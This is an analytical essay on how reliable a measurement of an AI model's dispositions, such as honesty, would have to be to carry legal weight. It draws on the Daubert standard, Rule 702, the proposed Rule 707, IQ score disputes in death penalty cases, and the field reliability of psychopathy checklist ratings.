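# How reliable a measurement of an AI model's dispositions must be to carry legal weight

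## What courts and regulators ask of a measurement

AI companies make formal statements about how their models tend to behave, and some carry legal consequences. A developer might write "this model is honest" in a risk report for a state regulator, a bid for a government contract or a prospectus for investors. These are all regulatory filings in the broad sense that they go to a government body or must be published by law, and false statements in them can bring a penalty. Calling a model honest attributes a disposition to it, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Courts have handled the same kind of claim about people for decades, mostly through psychological tests. They consider intelligence tests when a defendant may have an intellectual disability, and psychopathy ratings when the question is how dangerous the defendant is.

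To be entitled to file the sentence about honesty, a company would first have to define "honest". The word could mean that a model makes no false statements, that it makes none it has reason to think false, or that it also avoids misleading by omission. Someone would then have to test the model against that definition with a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, would not be enough, because a model that can give the right answer can also give a wrong one.

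Positive capability results are easier to defend than propensity results, because one clean success shows that the model can do the task. (A failure may only show that the testers did not bring out the ability.) A propensity result is a rate over some set of situations, and the choice of situations matters as much as the rate. Suppose a model tells no lies in 1,000 test conversations. The claim "this model is honest" would leave out two limits on that result: by the usual statistical bound, the true rate of lying could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to conversations like the ones in the test.

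### Admission, weight and liability

The law could put the honesty figure to three uses, and it applies a different standard to each.

If the figure comes up in a lawsuit, a judge first decides whether to admit it, that is, whether the jury may hear it. If it is admitted, the jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decides how much weight to give it, meaning how far to believe it, after cross-examination and testimony from the other side's experts. No minimum reliability applies at this second stage, so a jury may accept a shaky measurement or ignore a good one.

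Liability for a false statement works differently, because no judge reviews the measurement before the company files its statement. A regulator, buyer or investor may later allege that the statement was false. The dispute is then about whether the statement was untrue or misleading, whether it was material (important enough to the reader's decision for its falsity to have legal consequences), and often what the company knew when it wrote it. The general federal statute on false statements to the government, for example, covers only material falsehoods that the speaker made knowingly and willfully. Statements to investors have their own legal tests.

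*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court decision that dominates American argument about scientific evidence, governs only whether courts admit such evidence. It does not bind a company drafting a filing or an official reading one. It is still a good yardstick for filings, because American law has no fuller account of when a measurement is sound enough to rely on. And if a dispute over a filing reached a federal court, both sides would probably call experts on whether the model was honest, and their testimony would have to satisfy *Daubert* to be admitted.

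A company can still meet one standard without meeting the other. It may have poor evidence for a claim that happens to be true, or it may have excellent evidence but mislead by leaving out the conditions under which its result holds.

### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the terms for expert testimony in federal courts. State courts have their own versions. The witness needs relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The proponent, the party offering the testimony, must then show the judge that

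- the expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge understand the evidence or decide a fact in dispute;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Much of this language goes back to *Daubert*, in which two families sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, over their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier human studies. The lower courts excluded the experts' testimony because their methods lacked general acceptance in the field. That test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court refused to admit results from an early lie detector. In *Daubert* the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had displaced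 *Frye*, and that judges must examine the method for themselves. It suggested that they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been through peer review, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. These are now known as the *Daubert* factors. The Court described the inquiry as flexible, and no single factor decides it.

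A company's honesty evaluation would meet some of these criteria better than others. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, which helps. But peer review is often missing, since developers publish many evaluations in their own model reports. Each developer also tends to follow its own protocol. The error rate is hard to establish because, to know how often a test wrongly labels a model's answer honest, the tester needs another way to find out when the model was being dishonest, and there is no agreed way to do this for many kinds of dishonesty.

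The Court also required "fit", meaning that a method must be valid for the particular purpose it is used for. In the Court's example, evidence about the moon's phases can help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but without further proof it will not help them decide whether a man was likely to behave irrationally that night. Similarly, a high score on a test where the model has no motive to deceive supports a claim about that situation, but it is weak support for a claim about how the model reports its own mistakes to a paying customer. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) the Court added that a judge may exclude an expert opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, even if each study behind it is respectable.

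*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to all expert testimony. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger, and the plaintiffs' engineer had blamed a defect, largely after looking at the tyre and feeling it. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's view that *Daubert* applied only to scientists and held that it also covers technical and other specialised knowledge. The judge may choose which factors suit the field, but experts must bring to court the same intellectual rigour as in their ordinary professional work. An AI tester therefore could not avoid scrutiny by describing the work as engineering or craft. Some people who probe models by hand rely mainly on experience. The official note to a 2000 amendment of Rule 702 allows for that, but the witness must explain how the experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis for it.

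The most recent amendment to Rule 702, which took effect in December 2023, states that the proponent must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. The Supreme Court had already adopted this standard for such preliminary questions in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) recounts that many courts and litigants had nonetheless been treating the requirements as matters of weight for the jury. The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. It now wants to add the same burden to Rule 104(a), the general provision on preliminary questions, and that proposal is open for public comment until February 2027.

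The amendment also changed the fourth requirement from whether the expert had reliably applied the method to whether the opinion itself reflects a reliable application. The committee wanted to curb overstatement, particularly by forensic examiners. In its note, it warns examiners against claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and advises judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where they can. The claim "This model is honest" is the same kind of overstatement when it is made without an error rate, conditions or a margin of error.

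All this describes the law as written; judges seldom apply it with such care to psychological tests.

### Two meanings of "reliability"

When courts call a method reliable, they mean, roughly, that it deserves trust, while psychologists mean that a test gives the same result when repeated. Courts mostly have in mind what psychologists call validity, which is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is supposed to measure. The Supreme Court addressed this difference in a footnote in *Daubert*, writing that "evidentiary reliability will be based upon scientific validity." Here, "legal reliability" refers to the court's sense, and "reliability" alone refers to the psychologist's.

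A supposed honesty test might measure how many facts a model knows. It could return the same score every day for a year, and so be highly reliable, but provide almost no information about honesty. Reliability does limit validity, though. In classical test theory, the standard mathematical account of test scores, a test's correlation with any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability coefficient, a number between 0 and 1. If the coefficient is 0.49, no correlation can be above 0.7. It therefore makes sense to check reliability first, because doing so takes less work and a test with low reliability cannot be highly valid.

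Psychologists measure reliability in several ways, depending on which source of inconsistency they want to detect. Three of these methods have fairly close counterparts in testing AI models.

| Kind of reliability | With a person | With a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test-retest | The same person takes the same test on two occasions | The model answers an identical prompt many times |
| Parallel-forms | The person takes two versions of the test, with different items meant to be equivalent | The model answers prompts that testers have reworded or reformatted without changing the meaning |
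| Inter-rater | Two evaluators score the same person | Two judges, human or AI, score the same answers |

Repeating an identical prompt reveals seed variance, the differences between answers that come from random sampling and computing noise. Repeat tests are easier to interpret for a model that starts each conversation afresh than for a person, who remembers the first test and may have practised since. If testers turn the sampling randomness down to zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, but that agreement may not hold at the settings customers use. Version updates raise a different problem, because the company may keep the product's name while changing the model behind it, and last month's score is then for a different model.

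Rewording a prompt shows how sensitive a model's answers are to phrasing. Publishers of human tests spend a lot of money building two equivalent forms, but anyone can rephrase a prompt in a minute, so there is little excuse for reporting a result from only one wording. Whether two wordings mean the same thing is sometimes debatable; adding "be frank" to a question, for example, arguably makes it a different question.

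Comparing judges matters because developers often use a model judge, an AI model that scores another model's behaviour. Two runs of one model judge lack even the partial independence of two psychologists trained at different universities, and judges from different companies may make the same mistakes if their training data overlap. Agreement between model judges can therefore overstate how well they would agree with a careful human. For human evaluators, field reliability also matters, meaning agreement in real cases rather than in research studies.

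A reliability coefficient is hard to interpret by itself, so psychologists convert it into a margin in the units of the test. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical distance between an observed score and the score that error-free testing would give:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of scores in the group, in other words how widely they spread, and r is the reliability coefficient. Take an imaginary honesty test on which models' scores have an SD of 10 points, with r at 0.84:

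SEM = 10 × √(1 − 0.84) = 10 × 0.4 = 4 points

About two-thirds of observed scores would then fall within 4 points of the error-free score, and about 95% within 8. A company that scored 90 and claimed to have beaten a rival that scored 86 would be relying on a difference no larger than the typical error in one score.

Applying the formula to AI models needs care. The coefficient reflects only the source of error that the testers varied. If they only repeated identical prompts, the 4 points leave out any variation that another wording or another judge would have caused, and the true margin is wider. The SD is also hard to establish. For a human intelligence test, it comes from a large sample of the population. AI models have no obvious population, only some current products and their earlier versions, and adding a few very bad models would raise both the SD and the coefficient. Testers of models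 can get around this in a way that testers of people can't, by running the whole test fifty times on one model with different wordings and judges and measuring the spread of the scores directly.

### Proposed Rule 707

The federal judiciary has been working on a rule about AI evidence. The rule would not settle how courts should treat claims about a model's character, but its drafting history is useful.

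In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended releasing a new Rule 707 for public comment. Its members had voted 8–1 for publication, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The proposed rule, quoted in part in National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), would let a court admit "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert only if it met the requirements of Rule 702. It would apply to evidence that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The committee had in mind someone who runs a facial recognition program without knowing how it works and reports the match to the jury. Rule 702 covers experts, and it does not clearly cover a person who, in Furman's phrase,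 merely "pressed the button".

Of the 59 written comments submitted by the February 2026 deadline, 3 supported the proposal without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics said the term "machine-generated" was far too broad, because it might cover emails and faxes, and that the exception for simple instruments was too vague. Others wanted separate standards for AI evidence. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, replied that the same output would then be held to one set of standards when an expert relied on it and another when no expert appeared.

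The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) made a more basic complaint. It argued that the rule would backfire by encouraging parties to bring unreliable evidence to trial. The reasoning is that more people will try to get AI output admitted without an expert if a rule sets out how to do it. The committee later wrote, in a draft note that Furman reproduces, that it did not mean to encourage parties to choose AI evidence over a live expert. Proponents can already try to offer such output with a certificate of authenticity or through a lay witness, but a formal route might make the practice more common.

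Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. One witness in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) thought it improbable that anyone would risk offering AI conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that this is already happening, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers supports the rule in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, on the ground that AI output often functions as expert testimony.

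The committee considered a revised draft on 7 May 2026. The draft replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exception for instruments, copied in the four requirements of Rule 702 and added a duty to notify the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though other proof would be acceptable in exceptional circumstances. Members preferred this draft but did not send it out for a second round of comment. Instead, they decided to have specialists in AI and law examine it in the autumn and to reconsider whether any rule was necessary. The Standing Committee, which reviews the advisory committee's proposals, received Rule 707 at its June meeting for information only.

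Little has changed since. The judiciary's next set of proposals, published in August, included Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not 707, according to U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged that an October symposium discuss a question about weight, namely whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), the committee met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, a separate item on its agenda. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already calculated in May that no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years.

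Rule 707 is not in force, and it would cover only a machine's output offered as evidence of something else, such as whether two works of art are similar or whose face is in a photograph. "This model is honest" is a claim about the machine's own tendencies, so an expert who testified to it would come under Rule 702, as an expert on tyres would.

Under the committee's draft note, judges would ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined the system, and whether the opposing party has enough information about how it works. A company that tested its own model's dispositions on private prompts and kept no logs would have trouble on nearly all of these points. If nobody can explain how a system works, the note says the judge should usually find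 that its reliability has not been shown, but the proponent may overcome this with an expert's account of how the system was trained and with validation studies showing a low error rate.

The draft rule might apply directly to a claim about a model's character in one situation. Suppose an AI judge produced the honesty score, and the company offered that score in court through an employee who ran the program but knew little about it. The score would then be AI output presented without an expert, so the company would have to show that the AI judge was reliable before the jury heard anything about the model it had scored.

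## IQ scores in death penalty cases

American courts have examined the error in psychological tests most closely in death penalty cases, where a few points on an IQ test can decide whether a state may execute someone. An IQ test measures ability rather than a disposition such as honesty, but it is among the best psychological measurements available. Publishers standardise the main tests on large samples, and the best have reliability coefficients above 0.95. If courts still struggle with these scores, they will probably struggle more with newer and rougher measurements of AI models.

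### How the margin of error entered constitutional law

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that executing people with an intellectual disability violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. The Court reasoned that the disability makes them less culpable and harder to deter. A jury had sentenced Daryl Atkins to death for a robbery and murder. He scored 59 on a standard IQ test given by a defence psychologist, who diagnosed mild "mental retardation", the term then in use. The state's expert gave him no intelligence test but thought him of "average intelligence, at least". The Court left the states to work out which defendants have the disability.

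The clinical definitions quoted in *Atkins* require significantly subaverage intellectual functioning and significant limitations in adaptive functioning (the skills of daily life, such as communication, self-care and work), both appearing before the age of 18. The first requirement traditionally means an IQ score of about 70 or lower, which is two standard deviations of 15 points below the mean of 100. But a footnote in the opinion put the usual cutoff at "between 70 and 75 or lower", and most of the later litigation has been about scores in that five-point range.

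Florida barred prisoners from presenting any other evidence of intellectual disability unless they had an IQ score of 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80, but the sentencing court excluded the two below 70 for evidentiary reasons, leaving 71 as his lowest. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule 5–4 in *Hall v. Florida* (2014). The majority found that Florida had treated the score as conclusive when experts would consider other evidence, and had ignored the test's standard error of measurement (SEM). Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that a score of 71 represents a range of 66 to 76 at 95% confidence. Under the ruling, when a score falls within the test's margin of error, the state must let the prisoner present other evidence, including evidence about everyday functioning.

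Justice Alito's dissent in *Hall* relied on the burden of proof. States may require prisoners to show that they are more likely than not disabled. He calculated that someone who scores 72 on a test with an SEM of 2 has only about a 17% chance of a true IQ of 70 or below, yet the majority's rule would let that person's claim proceed. (The real figure is probably a little lower, since more people have IQs in the mid-70s than in the 60s.) He also objected that a margin of five points was too generous to Hall, whose latest test had an SEM of 2.16. The statistics are sound, but the majority only allowed the hearing to continue, and Hall still had to prove his disability on all the evidence. This is a good answer to Alito only if other evidence can properly bear on intellectual functioning, which the justices were still debating in 2026.

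The U.S. Supreme Court had earlier considered the error ranges of IQ scores in *Moore v. Texas* (2017). Bobby James Moore had seven IQ scores on record. The first state court to hear his disability claim averaged six of them, leaving out a 59, and got 70.66. Texas's highest criminal court rejected five scores as unreliable and kept a 74 and a 78. It then disregarded the lower part of their error ranges, partly because Moore had seemed depressed when he took one of the tests and so might have underperformed. The Supreme Court held that the score of 74 had an error range of 69 to 79, so Texas had to consider Moore's everyday functioning. Other sources of imprecision, such as his mood on the day, could not narrow the test's own error range.

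Moore's average score was below the line, on it or well above it, depending on which tests a court accepted. All seven of his scores average 69, the six average just over 70, and the two that the Texas court kept average 76.

### Joseph Smith's five scores

A jury convicted Joseph Smith of a 1997 murder in Alabama, and the trial judge sentenced him to death. Alabama requires a prisoner to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that his IQ is 70 or below and that he meets the other two parts of the definition. Smith never scored as low as 70. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) give his record as follows.

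| Test | Score | Range reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First test in his school records | 75 | None given |
| Second test in his school records | 74 | None given |
| Defence test for sentencing, 1998 | 72 | 69 to 75 (one SEM either side) |
| Test by his own expert, for a federal hearing | 78 | 72 to 83 (95% confidence) |
| Test by the state's expert, 2017 | 74 | 70 to 79 (95% confidence) |

The ranges aren't comparable because they use different confidence levels. The one for the 1998 test covers one SEM on either side of the score, roughly a 68% interval. At 95%, it would run from about 66 to 78. For the last test, Justice Thomas cited a 90% interval of 71 to 78. Whether the range around a score of 74 reaches the cutoff therefore depends on which conventional confidence level is used, and, as Justice Alito complained, the Court has never said which one to use.

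The federal trial court called it a "close case". It accepted that several scores in the 70s counted against Smith's claim, but found that they were not consistently high enough to dismiss the lowest as an outlier or ignore the margins of error. It then heard evidence about his daily life, and in 2021 it found that he was intellectually disabled. The appeals court agreed in 2023, in an opinion that seemed to mean that a prisoner met the IQ requirement whenever the bottom of the range around his lowest score was 70 or less. In 2024 the Supreme Court asked the appeals court whether it had meant that. The appeals court replied that it had not, and that it had considered the scores together, in the context of the expert testimony.

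The justices then agreed to decide how courts should consider the cumulative effect of several scores. They heard argument in December 2025 but dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 as "improvidently granted", meaning they should not have taken it up. The ruling against executing Smith stands, but courts have no national rule for combining scores.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought *Hamm* was a poor case for making a rule on how to weigh multiple IQ scores. Alabama itself said it was not proposing any single formula. It offered several methods, including the median, the average, a composite score, the overlap between error ranges and the highest score alone. None of the three experts at the hearing had used any of these, and no state legislature or appeals court had required one. She thought the trial court had done what an American Psychological Association handbook recommends,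 which is to look at the 95% interval for each score and interpret the whole set with clinical judgment.

In the principal dissent, Alito wrote that courts needed guidance and could find it in the psychological literature. He would let a court calculate a composite score, take the median if the 95% intervals all overlap, or have an expert judge where the scores cluster. If the result was above 70, the court could reject the claim on that ground alone. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Gorsuch joined this part of the opinion. Only Thomas joined the part in which Alito called the lower courts' analysis of Smith's scores unsound. Thomas also wrote separately that the Court should overrule *Atkins*.

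Alito objected to the rule that the appeals court had seemed to adopt in 2023. He imagined a defendant tested every year at school, with five scores of 100, five in the 90s, one in the 80s and one of 71. Nobody would think this person disabled, yet under the rule the claim could proceed because of the 71. The objection is convincing, and Sotomayor did not defend the rule. She replied that the appeals court had since disowned it.

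### Averaging the scores

How much Smith's five scores tell us together depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose that each test has a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.97. These are assumptions for the sake of the example, since the five tests were not identical. The SEM is then

15 × √(1 − 0.97) ≈ 2.6 points

and the 95% interval around the score of 72 is 72 ± 1.96 × 2.6, or about 66.9 to 77.1.

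The five scores average 74.6. If the tests' errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the average is 2.6 / √5, or about 1.2 points. The interval then narrows to 72.3–76.9, which is entirely above 70.

Now suppose that some of the error has a common source. Perhaps all five tests lean on a kind of question that Smith finds unusually hard, or unusually easy, for reasons that have little to do with his general ability. If *s* is the share of the error variance that the tests have in common, and *n* is the number of tests, then

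standard error of the average = SEM × √(s + (1 − s)/n)

| Share of error variance in common | Standard error of the average | 95% interval around 74.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.2 | 72.3 to 76.9 |
| Half | 2.0 | 70.7 to 78.5 |
| All | 2.6 | 69.5 to 79.7 |

In the last row, five tests give no smaller a margin of error than one. In the middle row, no number of additional tests of the same sort could bring the margin below 3.6 points either side, because averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs from test to test.

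These figures mostly support Alito's position. Even in the last row, his method would give only about a 4% chance that Smith's true score is 70 or below. Smith's average score over many such tests would very probably be above 70.

In 2012, the psychologist Kevin McGrew advised against ever using the plain average to summarize a person's IQ scores. He thought the median was better (Smith's is 74), but he recommended a composite score calculated with a method by his colleague Joel Schneider. Alito cites Schneider's method with approval.

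The composite corrects a problem of scale. A score of 70 on one test means performance two standard deviations below the population mean. Averages over five tests are less spread out than single scores, because few people do equally badly on all five. An average of 74.6 is therefore rarer than a single score of 74.6, and on a scale that ranks people against the population it should get a lower number. If *c* is the typical correlation between the tests,

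composite = 100 + (average − 100) / √((1 + (n − 1)c)/n)

With *c* at 0.8, the divisor is about 0.92 and Smith's 74.6 becomes 72.3. With *c* at 0.9, it becomes 73.5. The correlation would have to be as low as about 0.65 for the composite to reach 70. As Alito noted, a composite also usually has a smaller standard error than any of the scores in it. Using one would therefore bring Smith's score closer to 70 but make it harder for him to argue that his IQ might be below 70.

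Sotomayor quoted a brief in which the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities argued that when all of a person's scores are far below 100, the true score is probably even lower. The association called this regression to the mean. The composite calculation gives some support to the conclusion, but regression to the mean ordinarily implies that the true score is closer to 100 than the measured one. Someone who scores 72 is a little more likely to have had bad luck than good, and at a reliability of 0.97 the best estimate of the true score is about 72.8.

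### Errors that push every score the same way

Alito also argued that a person's higher scores deserve more weight. Anxiety, lack of sleep, another mental disorder or deliberate failure can lower a score, and he quoted a psychiatrist who saw "no reason why" a score would come out too high. But lucky guessing and practice from earlier tests can raise a score, and the majority in *Hall* had listed both among the ordinary sources of error.

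Practice effects arise because people who have taken a test before know what to expect and may remember some of the items. The gain is usually largest when the second test comes soon after the first. Averaging more scores cannot remove it, because each further test is also taken with practice. Each side hired an expert to test Smith for the federal hearing, and his own expert got the 78, although the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, complained that Alabama had made him take the test numerous times despite the risk of practice effects. The last score was lower than the one before, so there is no obvious sign of a large practice effect, though differences between the tests could hide one.

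Outdated norms also inflate scores. An IQ score compares a person with the sample that took the test when the publisher standardised it. In the United States, average performance rose by roughly 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Someone compared with norms set 15 years ago may therefore score 4 or 5 points too high. Four examiners using the same old norms would all make this error, and their agreement could make the inflated score look accurate.

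The opinions in *Hamm* do not discuss the age of the norms behind Smith's scores. If all five scores were 4.5 points too high, correcting them would lower his average from 74.6 to 70.1. That bias would matter more than anything in the table above, and it would not show up in the SEM or the spread of the scores.

Kennedy had made the general point in *Hall* that a flawed test, or one that examiners keep giving in the same flawed way, can produce similar scores again and again. Alito objected that by the same logic even repeated scores of 100 would settle nothing. He thought courts should throw out the bad tests and trust the rest. But known biases of this kind amount to a few points, which can matter a great deal to someone who scores 74 and hardly at all to someone who scores 100. And a court can throw out a bad test only if somebody has noticed the flaw.

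In his *Hamm* dissent, Alito defined "true IQ", as psychometricians do, as the score a person would average over a long run of independent tests. An error that occurs on every test is therefore part of the true score. Repeated testing can establish what Smith would tend to score, but whether his scores reflect his intellectual functioning is a question of validity and needs a different kind of evidence.

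### Evidence of everyday functioning

Courts consider everyday functioning because the definition of intellectual disability requires it, so someone with a low score who copes well with daily life does not have the disability. Near the cutoff, this evidence also helps check the score. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, quoted in *Hall*, warns that IQ scores may not be enough to assess how a person reasons in real situations. School reports and relatives' memories have their own faults, but they are not affected by outdated test norms or practice at IQ tests.

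At 13, Moore did not understand the days of the week or the seasons and could barely tell the time. On standardised measures of adaptive functioning, he scored about two standard deviations below the mean in all three areas tested: conceptual, social and practical. The Texas court weighed this evidence against the facts that he had lived on the streets, mowed lawns and played pool for money, and that he had improved in prison. The Supreme Court majority in *Moore* said that clinicians look for deficits, do not offset them with unrelated strengths, and are wary of judging anyone by behaviour in a setting as controlled as a prison.

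The Texas court had also used seven questions it had devised itself, including whether the prisoner could lie effectively and whether the crime had taken planning. It cited no medical authority for them, and even the three dissenters in *Moore* agreed that using them was unacceptable. Evidence used to check an IQ score can be as unreliable as the score, and informal impressions of what a disabled person is like are a poor substitute for a systematic method.

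Smith's school had classified him as "educable mentally retarded" in seventh grade, and the trial court heard that he had not kept a bank account and had trouble buying groceries. But he read at an eleventh-grade level, which the state's expert called "totally inconsistent" with intellectual disability. The court admitted that its decision depended largely on which expert it believed.

Alito objected to this partly on legal grounds. He wrote that if Texas could not use facts about Moore to raise his estimated IQ, the federal courts could not use Smith's grocery shopping to lower his. Sotomayor answered that the trial court had not changed the error ranges, but had accepted that they did not settle the matter and then considered other evidence of Smith's intellectual functioning. Her argument is stronger if intellectual functioning means something broader than a test score, as clinicians say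 it does. The Arc, a disability organisation, argued in *Hamm v. Smith* (2025), its summary of a brief it joined, that having several scores does not justify skipping the rest of the assessment. Still, it is a problem if trouble with groceries counts both as evidence of low intellectual functioning and as a deficit in daily life, because the definition makes these separate requirements and a prisoner is supposed to prove each of them.

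Alito predicted that without firm rules on IQ, these cases would become battles of experts. He is probably right, but his third method, in which an expert judges where the scores cluster, would not prevent those battles.

### When a score falls near a legal cutoff

A company could easily get a score like Smith's. If a government contract requires an AI model to answer honestly in at least 95% of test conversations, and the company's model scores between 95.5% and 96.5% across five runs, the company would want to report a pass.

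A report on an AI model's dispositions should first give the margin of error, its confidence level and the sources of error it covers. If five runs of a test use the same prompts and the same model judge, they resemble five IQ tests scored with the same outdated norms. Close agreement between the runs shows that random variation is small, but not whether the model judge is consistently too lenient. A sixth run would not reveal that error, though new wordings, new scenarios and a different model judge might.

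It should also report every administration of the test and explain why it discarded any of them. Moore's average moved by 7 points depending on which tests a court kept, but both sides could at least see all seven results. A buyer who receives only a company's final figure cannot tell whether someone discarded a 93% run as faulty.

Finally, a single score should not decide the matter when its margin of error includes the cutoff. The buyer could ask for evidence that does not depend on the test, such as a sample of the model's conversations with real customers that people have checked for accuracy. Collecting and checking that evidence also requires a method, for the same reasons that the Supreme Court rejected the Texas court's seven questions.

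The analogy does not extend to who gets the benefit of the doubt. In *Hall*, the prisoner could pursue his claim if the range of his score included 70, because the Court feared executing someone it should have spared. A company that certifies its own model bears the burden of proof, so doubt counts against it. It can truthfully report a range of 94% to 98%, but that range does not show that the model meets the 95% requirement.

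## Psychopathy ratings in court

Of the psychological measures that courts use, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) is the closest counterpart to the claim "this model is honest". The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed it to rate how psychopathic someone is, and expert witnesses use it to tell judges and juries what a person is like and, often, what they will probably do. It partly rates dishonesty, because the traits it covers include pathological lying and a tendency to con and manipulate people.

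### What the checklist measures

A trained evaluator interviews the person, reads the available records and rates 20 items. An item gets 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it clearly applies, so totals run from 0 to 40. Some items, which psychologists call Factor 1, describe personality traits such as superficial charm, shallow emotions and lack of remorse. Others, called Factor 2, describe an impulsive and antisocial way of life, such as juvenile delinquency and having had parole or another conditional release revoked. An evaluator can look up a revoked parole in a file, but has to judge whether remorse is real.

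Evaluators commonly treat a score of 30 or more as psychopathy. Hare's manual describes this as a cutoff of convenience, and most research suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree. The total score also doesn't show which traits a person has, so two people can each score 20 without having any traits in common.

### When the law asks about character

In most American trials, nobody may use a psychopathy rating to show what the defendant did. Federal Rule of Evidence 404 bars evidence of a person's character when it is offered to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion, and the states have similar rules. A prosecutor cannot prove a fraud by calling a psychologist to testify that the defendant is a habitual liar. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that character is relevant, but "is said to weigh too much with the jury".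 Defendants in criminal cases may still offer evidence of their own good character, which allows the prosecution to answer it, and either side may attack a witness's truthfulness. Courts can also admit evidence of earlier misconduct for other purposes, such as proving motive or identity.

When a court must decide what to do with someone, the person's character is directly at issue. Most of the federal evidence rules, including Rule 404, do not apply at sentencing. In Texas, jurors in a death penalty case must decide whether the defendant would probably commit violent crimes that make him "a continuing threat to society". The jury that sentenced Quintin Jones to death in 2001 found that he would, according to the court papers attached to his *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2021), which asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear his case. In their *Statement of Concerned Experts*, DeMatteo, Hart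 and colleagues (2020) counted 29 states with the death penalty, of which three required jurors to consider future dangerousness as a reason for a death sentence and 15 permitted it.

Some states and the federal government can also confine a sexual offender after his prison term ends. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas law that required the state to prove that the man had a mental abnormality or personality disorder that made him likely to commit further predatory sexual violence. His past crimes alone were not enough. Parole boards also must judge how someone will behave after release. Evaluators use the PCL-R in all these settings.

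A company that files a claim that its model is honest is also asserting a disposition, and the reader will use the claim to predict what the model will do. Rule 404 would probably not exclude such evidence from a lawsuit anyway, because it covers the character of "a person".

### Agreement on paper and in contested cases

Two psychologists rated Jones for psychopathy for his sentencing hearing. One gave him a score of 31, at about the 88th percentile of male prisoners, told the jury that he was a psychopath and linked this to future danger. The other gave him 9.5, between the 8th and 9th percentiles. Texas executed him in May 2021, a week after the state's highest criminal court refused to consider his argument that the psychological evidence had been false and misleading.

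Psychologists usually report agreement between evaluators as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when they agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no better than chance. For a single rating, Hare's 2003 manual gives 0.86 for male offenders, 0.88 for male patients in forensic hospitals and 0.94 for female offenders. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is about 3 points. These figures come largely from research, in which trained raters score people under controlled conditions and no legal case depends on the result.

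Field reliability varies far more. The table uses figures from the statement and from a published reply by Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*. The last column uses the SEM formula with a standard deviation of 8 points, the value implied by the manual's figures for male offenders. These margins are rough because the true spread differs between groups.

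| Setting | People rated twice | ICC | Approximate SEM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual, male offenders | Several pooled samples | 0.86 | 3.0 points |
| Canadian sexual offenders referred for treatment | 178 | 0.90 | 2.5 points |
| Florida commitment evaluations | 69 | 0.84 | 3.2 points |
| Canadian court cases | 102 | 0.59 | 5.1 points |
| American commitment cases | 29 | 0.58 | 5.2 points |
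| Belgian offenders, rated in prison and in hospital | 74 | 0.42 | 6.1 points |
| Texas commitment trials, opposing experts | 23 | 0.39 | 6.2 points |

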